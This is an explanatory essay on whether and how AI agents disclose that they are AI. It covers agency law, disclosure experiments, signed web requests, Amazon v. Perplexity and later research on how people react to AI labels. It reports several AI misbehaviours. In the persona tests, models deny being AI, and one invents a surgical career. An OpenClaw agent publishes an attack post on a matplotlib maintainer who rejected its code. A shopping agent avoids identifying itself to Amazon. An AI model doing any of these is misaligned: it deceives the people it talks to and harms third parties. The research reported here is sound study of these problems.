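### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

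Deborah DeMott, a law professor who drafted the Restatement, thinks that agency law does not apply directly to AI agents. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews her argument. Legal agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The agent owes loyalty to the principal and can be liable for losses, so it needs its own assets. Software cannot consent and owns nothing. DeMott therefore calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and does not consider it the legal agent of either.

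DeMott would still borrow the doctrine of apparent authority, which protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that a representative had permission to act. Under this doctrine, a company that presents an AI to the public as able to make deals could not escape a deal by showing that the AI had departed from its instructions. Mik doubts that this is necessary. If the AI is a tool, the company is responsible for what it does with the tool, without any theory of representation.

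Mik also doubts that people see two parties when they deal with a company's chatbot. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger about fares, and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Her objection is strong for a company's own chatbot, because customers already know which company they are dealing with. It is weaker when an agent phones a restaurant on a stranger's behalf, because the person who answers needs to know that the agent is calling for someone else, and for whom.

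Other scholars find more use for agency law. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) agrees that AI systems are not legal persons but argues that existing doctrines, including agency, can attribute the systems' actions to identifiable humans. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law to identify problems such as divided loyalty and hidden information, but warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl's second article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), treats agency law as a list of harms to avoid and proposes preventing them through software design.

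Under either view, the restaurateur has a claim against the agent's user. If the agent is a tool, her contract is with the user, and if agency law applies by analogy, the contract binds the user as principal. But she cannot enforce the claim if she cannot find out who the user is. This is the best argument for the Commission's demand that agents name their principal, even though Article 50(1) does not clearly support that demand.

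The demand treats machines more strictly than people. A company that wants to buy land anonymously in the EU could often still send a human buyer, but under the guidelines an AI negotiator would have to name the company. The difference is reasonable as long as the human buyer can be made to pay and the software cannot. It would be harder to justify if the AI's provider guaranteed the deal, or if the agent paid a deposit before the seller committed.

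## How AI agents disclose themselves in practice, and where this fails, 2024–2026

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, seven months before the EU's disclosure duty took effect. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally left disclosure to those businesses.

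The Index also makes the stronger claim that most agents do not disclose themselves. Its method cannot show that, because the researchers read public documents and wrote to the companies but did not test the agents. An agent may identify itself on every call even if its maker never documented this. However, the count doesn't distinguish between telling users and telling third parties, so some of the other nine agents may not inform third parties.

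### Five layers, and who can remove each

An agent can identify itself in five ways, and somebody can switch off every one of them.

| Layer | Example | Who can remove it | Who can perceive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the model | The model admits to being an AI when someone asks | Whoever writes its instructions, or anyone who retrains an open model | The other party in the conversation |
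| Developer's instructions | "Tell every caller that you are an AI" | Whoever writes the instructions | The other party in the conversation |
| Label | A line at the top of an email | The business that runs the agent | Anyone who reads it |
| User-agent string | The name a program gives a website when it connects | Whoever runs the program | The website's server |
| Signature | Proof that a request comes from the holder of a published key | The agent's operator, by not signing | A server that checks signatures |

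A system prompt contains the instructions that a developer or business gives the model before a conversation starts. The other party normally doesn't see it.

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues for relying more on training models to admit to being AI whenever someone asks directly. A fraudster can leave off a label, a phone call has no screen to show one, and software that detects watermarks in AI-generated speech still struggles during live calls. With disclosure on request, people who enjoy role-play could continue without interruption, and anyone in doubt could check.

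They describe this as the only mechanism that a business using the model cannot remove by itself. That is an aim for future models, because their experiment shows that a business can remove it from current ones with one sentence.

### Asking a model whether it is human

Three sets of experiments tested whether models admit to being AI. Gausen and colleagues asked each model direct questions in 20 wordings, sometimes after giving it a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane. *RealityTest* (2026), a later benchmark from the AI Security Institute, used questions typed or spoken by people in 49 countries and gave models roles such as a bank's customer service agent. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) told models they were experienced professionals and asked how they had acquired their knowledge. In all three, another AI model classified the answers, and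 the researchers checked samples by hand.

| | Gausen and colleagues | *RealityTest* | Diep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 in text, 2 of them also in voice | 17 in text, 6 in speech | 16 in text |
| Trials | 7,000 per model in text | More than 1.7 million answers in total | 19,200 answers in total |
| Disclosure with no persona | Almost 100% for most models | 75–91% for the six best | 99.8–99.9% |
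| Disclosure with a role or persona | Under 50% for most models | 8–92% in text, 10–57% in speech | 36.2% |
| Disclosure when told to hide it | Below 1.5% in text | 3–27% for the six best | Not tested |

The models readily disclosed that they were AI unless they were given a role to play. The roles in *RealityTest* included no instructions about identity, yet GPT-4o disclosed in only 13% of its answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 92%. The speech results matter most for people who answer the phone. When asked directly, even the best speech model disclosed that it was an AI in only 57% of its answers.

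It is less clear whether voice itself makes models less likely to disclose that they are AI. Gausen and colleagues found that GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice than in text. *RealityTest* found slightly lower rates in speech for all four models it tested both ways, but its spoken and written questions differed.

Diep's figure of 36.2% should be read differently because nobody in that experiment asked the models outright whether they were AI, so a model could avoid the subject without denying anything. Some went much further, and one described attending medical school, completing a six-year residency and performing thousands of operations. Models playing a neurosurgeon disclosed that they were AI in 24% of answers, compared with 60% for those playing a financial adviser, so a company that tests its agent in one role learns little about how it will behave in another.

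The wording of the instructions strongly affected disclosure. In a further experiment with the neurosurgeon persona, which produced 12,800 answers, the disclosure rate was 22.7% under the original instructions and 66.6% when Diep added a sentence telling the models to be honest if anyone asked what they really were. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. A business that wants its agent to be truthful can therefore increase disclosure by adding a specific sentence, but it has to test the result, because the same sentence lowered disclosure by eight percentage points in one model.

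A business that wants to hide the AI can do so more easily. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI in close to 90% of its answers without a role, but in fewer than 5% once *RealityTest* added "Never say you are AI." When Gausen and colleagues put a contrary instruction, always to disclose when asked, before the persona, disclosure stayed below 25%. The instruction not to disclose works like the pause function that UN and EU rules now forbid on vehicle alert sounds, except that the person talking to the AI cannot see that someone has used it.

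Gausen and colleagues suggest training models to resist such instructions, so that a business could choose the agent's name and manner but could not make it deny being an AI. They also propose a filter that recognises questions about identity and corrects evasive answers. Either measure would help only if the model's provider controlled it. All the models in these experiments date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may resist such instructions better.

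Even a model that always answered truthfully would leave many people uninformed. When *RealityTest* asked people what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI, only 31% of their replies were direct questions about it. Other replies were questions about the speaker's life ("Are you married?") or requests for something an AI might be unable to do. On a dating site, people seldom asked directly, probably because the question could offend a real match. Strauss, the restaurateur, did ask his caller directly, but these figures suggest most people would not.

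### A signed web request, from key to verification

An agent that uses a website doesn't talk to anyone, so its makers need some other way to identify it. The oldest is the user-agent string, a line of text that a program sends to a website to identify itself. According to Staufer and colleagues, the makers of seven of the 30 agents published stable strings and the internet addresses their agents connect from. Six agents used strings resembling those of the ordinary Chrome browser. One company, Browser Use, advertised that its agent could get past systems that block bots and browse "like a human".

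The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes Staufer as saying that website operators can no longer tell human visitors, legitimate agents and content-copying bots apart. This claim is too strong for agents whose makers publish their IP addresses, but a user-agent string alone doesn't prove which agent is visiting, since any program can copy it.

A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a method for signing automated web requests. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

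1. The company behind the agent has already generated a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file on its own website.
2. The agent prepares a request for a page on the ticket site. It lists what the signature will cover, including the ticket site's domain name and the address where the company publishes its keys. It adds the times at which the signature begins and expires, and a fingerprint of the right key.
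3. The agent signs this information with the private key and sends the signature in the request's headers, the technical lines that accompany every web request.
4. The ticket site's server reads the address, fetches the company's key file over a secure connection and finds the key that matches the fingerprint. It can store the key for later requests.
5. The server checks the signature and the expiry time. The site then decides whether to admit the agent, limit it or block it.

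The draft's example key belongs to a widely used scheme called Ed25519. The private key is a very large number $a$, and the public key is $A = aB$, where $B$ is a fixed point on a curve that everybody knows. To sign a message $M$, the agent takes a new secret number $r$ and computes

$$R = rB,\qquad h = \mathrm{hash}(R, A, M),\qquad S = r + ha,$$

with the last sum wrapping round at a fixed limit. It sends $R$ and $S$. The server works out $h$ for itself and checks that

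$$SB = R + hA.$$

The two sides match because $SB = rB + haB$. If anyone changes the signed text, $h$ changes and the check fails. Nobody without $a$ can produce a valid $S$, and no publicly known method can work out $a$ from $A$ on an ordinary computer in a realistic time.

Engineers at the ticket site SeatGeek tested their own signature-checking software on real requests from OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, using the public key on OpenAI's website. Arcjet's *User agent strings to HTTP signatures* explains that the agent needs a signature because it controls a real Chrome browser, so its user-agent string looks like an ordinary person's. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the Index that signed its requests. Gupta's *Verify an AI Agent* reports that Anthropic was also signing requests by August 2026.

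A valid signature proves only that somebody holding a key from that address signed the request. It does not show that the company is honest or that the user authorised the purchase. A dishonest operator can also abandon one address and set up another. An eavesdropper who copies a signature covering only the domain name can reuse it on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and the one in its example lasts about three hours. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) would attach a company's name and contact details to its keys, but sites would still have to decide whether to believe those details.

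Site operators also can't infer anything from a missing signature, because most web requests don't carry one, whether they come from people, older software or agents whose operators prefer to stay hidden.

### Why the signature does not reach the restaurateur

If an agent books a table through a platform that checks signatures, the platform's server receives proof that the request came from, say, OpenAI's agent. The restaurant's screen shows a name, a time and a party of six, and the staff learn about the agent only if the platform tells them. This is why the European Commission does not accept a machine-readable marking alone as notice to a person.

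The platform could easily add "booked by an AI agent" to the reservation. For bookings through online forms, where EU law probably requires no notice, this may be the most practical way to tell the staff. It would not help with phone bookings, because the signature scheme covers only web requests.

A signature also identifies the company behind the agent, not the customer. Meunier and Major's scheme does not authenticate users, and they advise against tying a key to one individual because websites could use it to track that person. The privacy concern is sound, but this design means a restaurant cannot use a signature to trace a customer who fails to appear.

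### Identifiers for individual agents

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and his colleagues have proposed more detailed identification. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, with an "agent card" of further information. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed this into an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance and accident history.

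An ID could include the company running the agent, any past incidents and a link to the agent that created this one. Some details could be restricted, so that the authorities could learn the user's identity but a shop could not. A restaurant could then report an agent that kept making false bookings without blocking the provider's other customers. It cannot do this with a signature shared by all of a provider's agents.

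The ID is useful only if the recipient can rule out three kinds of fraud. Someone could alter the ID in transit, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Secure connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. To prevent the third, the issuer has to bind the ID to what the original agent sends. Even with these protections, the recipient must trust the issuer.

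Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most justified where agents make payments or contact real people. They recommended limited trials in which services would still admit agents without an ID. That is reasonable for an untested system, but it lets anyone with something to hide use an agent without an ID. People who run an agent on their own computer may have no company to issue one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users, and that websites serving both people and agents would find it hard to require them.

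### Amazon v. Perplexity

Websites can block agents they recognise, so companies have a reason to keep their agents unrecognisable. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon refused permission before Comet's release and that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon detect and block the assistant.

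Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. It said it could not distinguish the assistant's activity from a human customer's. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports a further complaint that AI traffic forces Amazon to filter out false ad views before it charges advertisers.

Perplexity replied that the assistant had done Amazon no real harm. According to Staufer and colleagues, the company also defended such tools more broadly, saying they "work just like a human assistant" for the user.

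In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court thought Amazon would probably win because the customers' permission did not replace Amazon's own. A federal appeals court overturned the order on 4 August (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, the appeals court reasoned that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, because the assistant acts only at the user's direction.

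The appeals court sent the case back to the district court, and Amazon said it was considering its next steps. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* notes that the judges limited their decision to the evidence so far and set no general rule about agents. They decided who was accessing the computers but left open whether an agent should identify itself. The EU duty would not settle that question for Amazon either, because it protects people and the assistant was dealing with a server.

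Perplexity's comparison to a human assistant is partly fair, since an assistant who logs in to an employer's account does not tell the shop. But Amazon has to separate people from software to bill its advertisers correctly, and unidentified agents make that harder. As long as identifying an agent mainly leads to a ban, companies in Perplexity's position will avoid identifying theirs. Websites could change that by giving identified agents access on reasonable terms, and restaurants that hang up on every AI caller could likewise accept calls from those that identify themselves.

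### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Users of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted 1,783 comments there over about four months without disclosing that AI had written them. They measured success by the "deltas" that users award to comments that change their minds, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers' accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

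404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers* reports that the university's ethics committee had warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. Ho (2025) adds that the study was part of a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation.

In a statement reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said that telling people "would have rendered the study unfeasible". They added that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal and the findings valuable.

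The Zurich researchers were probably right that a notice would have changed how people responded, but that does not show that they had to experiment on people who had not agreed to it. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without posting anything. Such a test would not have shown how people react in a live argument, but the researchers could also have approached the moderators, who had helped other researchers before. Checking each comment did not protect anyone from the main deception, because the reviewers let invented life stories through.

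Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell University lab that studies online communities, worried that the forum's users would no longer trust that they were talking to people. Such a loss of trust also harms users who never saw one of the comments. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

### An agent's attack on a volunteer programmer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small improvement to the code. Willison (2026) thought the submission was clearly AI-generated, and the crustacean emoji in the account's profile suggested that it was running OpenClaw, an agent program that people can run themselves. After Shambaugh rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and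 "gatekeeping".

When The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported the case, nobody had claimed responsibility and the agent was still active. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the only defence offered at that point, which was the post's claim that Shambaugh had closed the submission because he had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors", not because the code was wrong. Even if that was a fair complaint about the project's policy, it did not justify searching a volunteer's past work for signs of hypocrisy. The operator came forward later, according to the list of follow-up posts in Shambaugh's account, which Longterm Wiki reproduces.

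Shambaugh called the episode the first known case of its kind. 404 Media was more cautious, referring to an "alleged" agent and noting that people had posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. How far a person steered the attack affects what we can learn about AI from the case, but Shambaugh had the same problem either way.

On Reddit, people did not know that they were arguing with an AI. Shambaugh could tell that an AI was involved, because the post complained about the treatment of AI agents. But he did not have the name of anyone who could stop the agent, correct the post or answer for it. A disclosure would have told him something new only if it named the person the AI was acting for. A spoken notice also does not address the harm done when agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026.

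## What disclosure changes in the people who receive it, 2019–2026

Researchers have often measured whether people notice a disclosure, believe it and change their behaviour, but seldom whether it leaves them better off. Suppose an AI agent phones a restaurant and opens by saying that it is an AI. The woman who answers may not hear this over the noise of the kitchen, or she may hear it and not believe it. If she believes it, she may still treat the agent as she would a human caller, and even if she acts differently, she may be no better off. A study that reports fewer sales or less trust may therefore not show that anyone was harmed.

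### Two experiments from 2019

*Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, to roughly the level of the inexperienced workers. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it, had much shorter calls, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

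The loss in sales was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and when the chatbot identified itself later in the call. Later disclosure helps the seller, but a customer who has already half agreed to buy learns that she is talking to a chatbot too late to use that information. EU law now requires disclosure no later than the first interaction.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to exploit the other. Some participants played with a person and others with a bot that learned during the game. The researchers told about half of the participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot and lied to the rest,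 which separated the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of the label.

People cooperated with the bot in 46% of decisions and with human partners in 41%, because cooperation between humans declined over the rounds while the bot sustained it. But people cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot. When the bot was truthfully identified, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, enough to eliminate its advantage. The gap was not significant in the first round but appeared in the second and third. The bot's response may then have widened it, because when people exploit the bot, it lowers its expectations and does less to restore cooperation.

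### Calls to truck drivers

Later evidence from real phone calls shows a much smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had the voice chatbot of a Chinese truck-sharing platform phone 11,000 drivers about loads they might carry. Some calls opened with a sentence identifying the caller as the company's AI customer service, and some contained interjections and filler words such as "uh", which had angered people when Google demonstrated Duplex. The results below, from the paper's online appendix, show the change in percentage points from a call with neither feature, in which roughly 85% of drivers responded and 35% were interested in the load.

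| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | −11.1 | +0.8, not significant |
| Interjections and filler words | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Both | +1.8, not significant | +15.0 |

The notice reduced the number of drivers who responded but did not measurably reduce interest in the platform's loads. Both columns cover the same 10,703 calls, so most of the drivers who dropped out would probably have turned the load down anyway. This result is very different from an 80% fall in sales. Drivers make a living from loads, and the chatbot left the price for a person to discuss later, so they had less reason to distrust the call than someone hearing an unexpected sales pitch. The notice was also less clear than it could have been because the chatbot went on to call itself "the dispatcher".

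Drivers gave more information to a chatbot that used filler words, and interest stayed high when it had also said that it was an AI. They may have found it easier to talk to. Or its voice may have led them to treat it as a person even though they had just heard it was a machine, in which case the disclosure did not serve its purpose.

### Labels, motives and persuasion

Labelling a message as AI-written mostly doesn't make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers an expert AI had written it, told others a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the readers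 who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the group's views shifted as far as those of readers who saw no label. The confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of the average shift.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested disclosure in live conversations in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure duty took effect. A chatbot argued with each of 1,500 British adults about one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

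Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 when people could read the instructions. Inattention doesn't explain the label's failure, because 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But they learned almost nothing from it, since 98–99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, said they had been talking to an AI. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about phone calls from an AI voice that could pass for human. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, which is closer to that case, only 31% of readers who saw no label thought the author was an AI, and the label still made no difference.

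Learning what a machine is trying to do seems to matter more than learning what it is. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) pooled several experiments and found that warnings cut the persuasive effect by 48% without significantly reducing people's general trust in AI. Warnings had less effect in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which tested banners above a chatbot that flattered its users. A plain AI label changed none of the measured outcomes. A warning about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

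Disclosure can change people's opinion of a machine more than their intention to rely on it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), showing users a chatbot's manipulative tactics lowered their belief in its good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, which put the average informed user below about 80% of uninformed users. Informed users' intention to rely on its advice fell by only 0.52 standard deviations. Measuring only trust would have made the disclosure look more protective than it was.

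### Who pays when trust falls

A notice can also harm the person who used the AI. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments in which people were trusted less after disclosing that they had used AI. Ober (2025) gives some of the results in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text, didn't prevent the loss of trust. Trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use.

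A user who hides the AI and isn't caught therefore does better than one who discloses it, which is a decent argument for making disclosure compulsory. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure carried a penalty even when it was compulsory, but if people obeyed the rule, the penalty would at least fall equally on everyone who uses AI.

Disclosure does not always lower trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) reports an experiment with 40 news readers in which a one-line statement about AI use left trust and subscriptions unchanged but led more readers to check the sources. Detailed statements lowered trust. With so few readers, the experiment could have missed a small fall in trust or subscriptions after the one-line notice, but the extra checking is what one would hope for from a notice. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports a positive effect when advertisers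 disclosed that ChatGPT had helped write their copy.

The closest evidence on agents that negotiate is an experiment from November 2026. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points, round after round. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. Each player saw the others labelled as human or AI, but everyone was human, so only the labels can explain any difference between players labelled human and players labelled AI.

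In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled as human. AI-labelled players were in the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for human-labelled players. Most of the gap in earnings came from the worse terms AI-labelled players got when they were in the deal. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind first offered 3.3 points to the human-labelled opponent and 2.4 to the AI-labelled one.

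Some groups had read that the AI acted independently, and others that it acted on behalf of a human. The gap was £0.160 a round in the first case and £0.148 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people bargained about as hard when the AI represented someone as when it acted independently. The European Commission wants agents to name the person or business they represent, and this experiment gives little reason to expect that doing so will get them better treatment. But the players never learned a name, and a supplier who knows Café Lumière might treat an agent better on hearing that it is calling for the café.

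The other players could share the points that AI-labelled players lost. A person who hears the notice may gain by bargaining harder. The loss falls on the person the agent represents, who may have sent it because she can't easily make the call herself.

### Hearing the same notice again and again

People who are told "this is an AI" ten times a day may stop noticing it. The Commission gives this as a reason not to overuse notices, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr list it among the limitations of their study, but there is little or no direct research on habituation to AI notices. In their data, 29.5% of people who had seen no label remembered seeing one. They may have inferred it from the chatbot's style, but even so, the result suggests that the label added little information.

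People who see a disclosure repeatedly may stop noticing it, which defeats its purpose. Or they may keep noticing it but lose their aversion to machines, in which case it still informs them. Sales would recover either way, so a company's sales figures would not show which had happened.

The existing experiments address only the aversion, and their results conflict. Luo and colleagues found a weaker reaction among customers who had used AI, whereas Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even among people who used AI often. Within a single session, the reaction lasted through 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and showed no clear change over ten rounds of bargaining. In both games, though, people were dealing for money with the partner the label described, so they had good reason to keep the label in mind.

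A good test of habituation to these notices would need to last months. Some small businesses could hear a notice on every AI call and others on only a few, and researchers could ask each business after a call whether the caller was a person or an AI. More mistakes in the first group would be evidence of habituation. The test should include some human callers, because otherwise a receptionist who assumed every caller was a machine would get a perfect score.

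### Reminding people in distress

In New York, a companion chatbot must remind users at least once every three hours that it is not a person and has no human feelings. California's narrower rule focuses on minors. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in February 2026 that such reminders may fail or even do harm. Their case appears in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and in *Ask the expert*, Higley's (2026) interview with Campos-Castillo.

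Studies show that people attached to a chatbot already know it is a machine. Many confide in it because a machine won't judge them or gossip. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder that the listener is a machine might deepen the dependence it is supposed to prevent. Reminders may also hurt users who get real comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't human, and may make lonely people feel lonelier. The gravest concern is that someone who learns that they can't be with the companion in this world will consider suicide. Campos-Castillo points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

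There are reasons to doubt this conclusion. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that chatbot conversations may leave people lonelier, so interrupting them with a reminder might help. *Tool or Companion?* attributes emotional dependence and self-harm to designs that make a tool seem like a companion, and a reminder at least works against that impression. Undark (2025) published a call for frequent reminders in emotionally sensitive conversations, combined with a duty to refer people at risk to human support. That combination partly addresses the concern about isolation, because users are told about someone who can help as well as reminded that the chatbot isn't human.

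*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), which analysed posts by users of the companion service Character.AI, suggests a different cause of distress. In one case, the chatbot's claims to be real made the user long for it to be real, and knowing that it was artificial then became painful. Stopping the chatbot from making such claims would remove that source of pain without timed reminders.

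Neither side can cite a trial of reminders. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right that legislators acted without evidence that reminders reduce attachment, but their evidence of harm is indirect, and its most alarming part rests on very few deaths. Their strongest argument is that a reminder set to appear every three hours does so whether the user is asking for a recipe or describing a plan to die. Researchers could ethically test reminders on volunteers who are not in crisis by varying when the reminders appear and tracking mood and daily use for several weeks.

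The argument is also narrower than its headline, since it concerns only people who chose a companion and know it is an AI. It gives no reason to withhold a first notice from a stranger on the phone, or to let a chatbot lie to a distressed person who sincerely asks whether it is human. Tech Policy Press agrees that a plain notice does little for companion users, partly because the legal duty may lapse once it is obvious that they are talking to an AI, but sees this as a reason to add other protections.

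### Preference or prejudice

Luo and colleagues blamed the lost sales on a subjective bias against objectively competent machines, but they measured only competence at selling. If the product is a loan that the customer doesn't need, a chatbot that sells as well as a proficient worker harms her, and a notice that makes her hang up saves her money. In *Artificial intelligence can improve sales by four times* (2019), Luo argues that chatbots benefit consumers because the saving on labour lowers prices, but this is true only to the extent that companies pass the saving on.

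Customers may also lose when the company does. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, compared AI and human debt collectors, but did not test disclosure notices. Borrowers whom an AI had called first had repaid less a year later and were more likely to miss later payments. Borrowers may benefit for a while from keeping the money, but missing further payments may not be good for them.

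Some people refuse to deal with an AI because of a mistaken belief. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied about 70,000 job applicants and found that those interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. An applicant who turned down the AI because she expected worse treatment would, on average, have lowered her chances. Disclosure does not always drive people away, however. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI survey interviewers, also cites evidence that most people are at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a human, especially about sensitive subjects.

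Other people have good reason to refuse a machine once they know it is one. In nine studies reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their emotional troubles. They rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed that a human had written them. A review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, finds that people rate AI's wording above human wording until they think a machine produced it. This change is reasonable if they want another person to have spent time on their troubles, which a machine cannot offer however good its sentences are. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* adds that participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply instead of taking an instant one from a chatbot, so they probably did want a person's attention.

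In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' game, the response to disclosure looks more like costly prejudice. Players who cooperated more earned more, whether their partner was a person or a bot (correlations of 0.52 and 0.58). The researchers told a further 190 people that treating the bot like a human tends to pay, but this made no difference. The correlations don't prove that cooperating caused the higher earnings, though. The players may also not have believed the advice, or may have been unwilling to help a machine that had no use for the money.

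The researchers asked whether society might let bots hide that they are bots where disclosure makes cooperation worse. A bot can't ask someone's permission to hide without giving itself away, so people would have to agree on a policy beforehand. The researchers compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. The comparison is flawed because a jury chooses the screen and benefits from it, while a company that hides its chatbot gives the customer no choice. A business could opt in by announcing that it accepts calls from AIs that don't identify themselves. Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that people should have a right to know in most situations, and at a minimum where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. That view is more persuasive where nobody has opted in.

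Better experiments could separate a preference from a prejudice.

| Experiment | Result that suggests a preference | Result that suggests a costly prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Tell buyers after the sale that they dealt with an AI, and let them cancel free of charge | Many cancel | Few cancel |
| Give people accurate figures on how well the AI serves customers like them | They still refuse it | They begin to accept it |
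| Offer a human for a small fee or a wait | Many take the offer | Few take it |
| Compare people who refused the AI with similar people who never had the chance to | They are as satisfied a year later | They are worse off and regret it |

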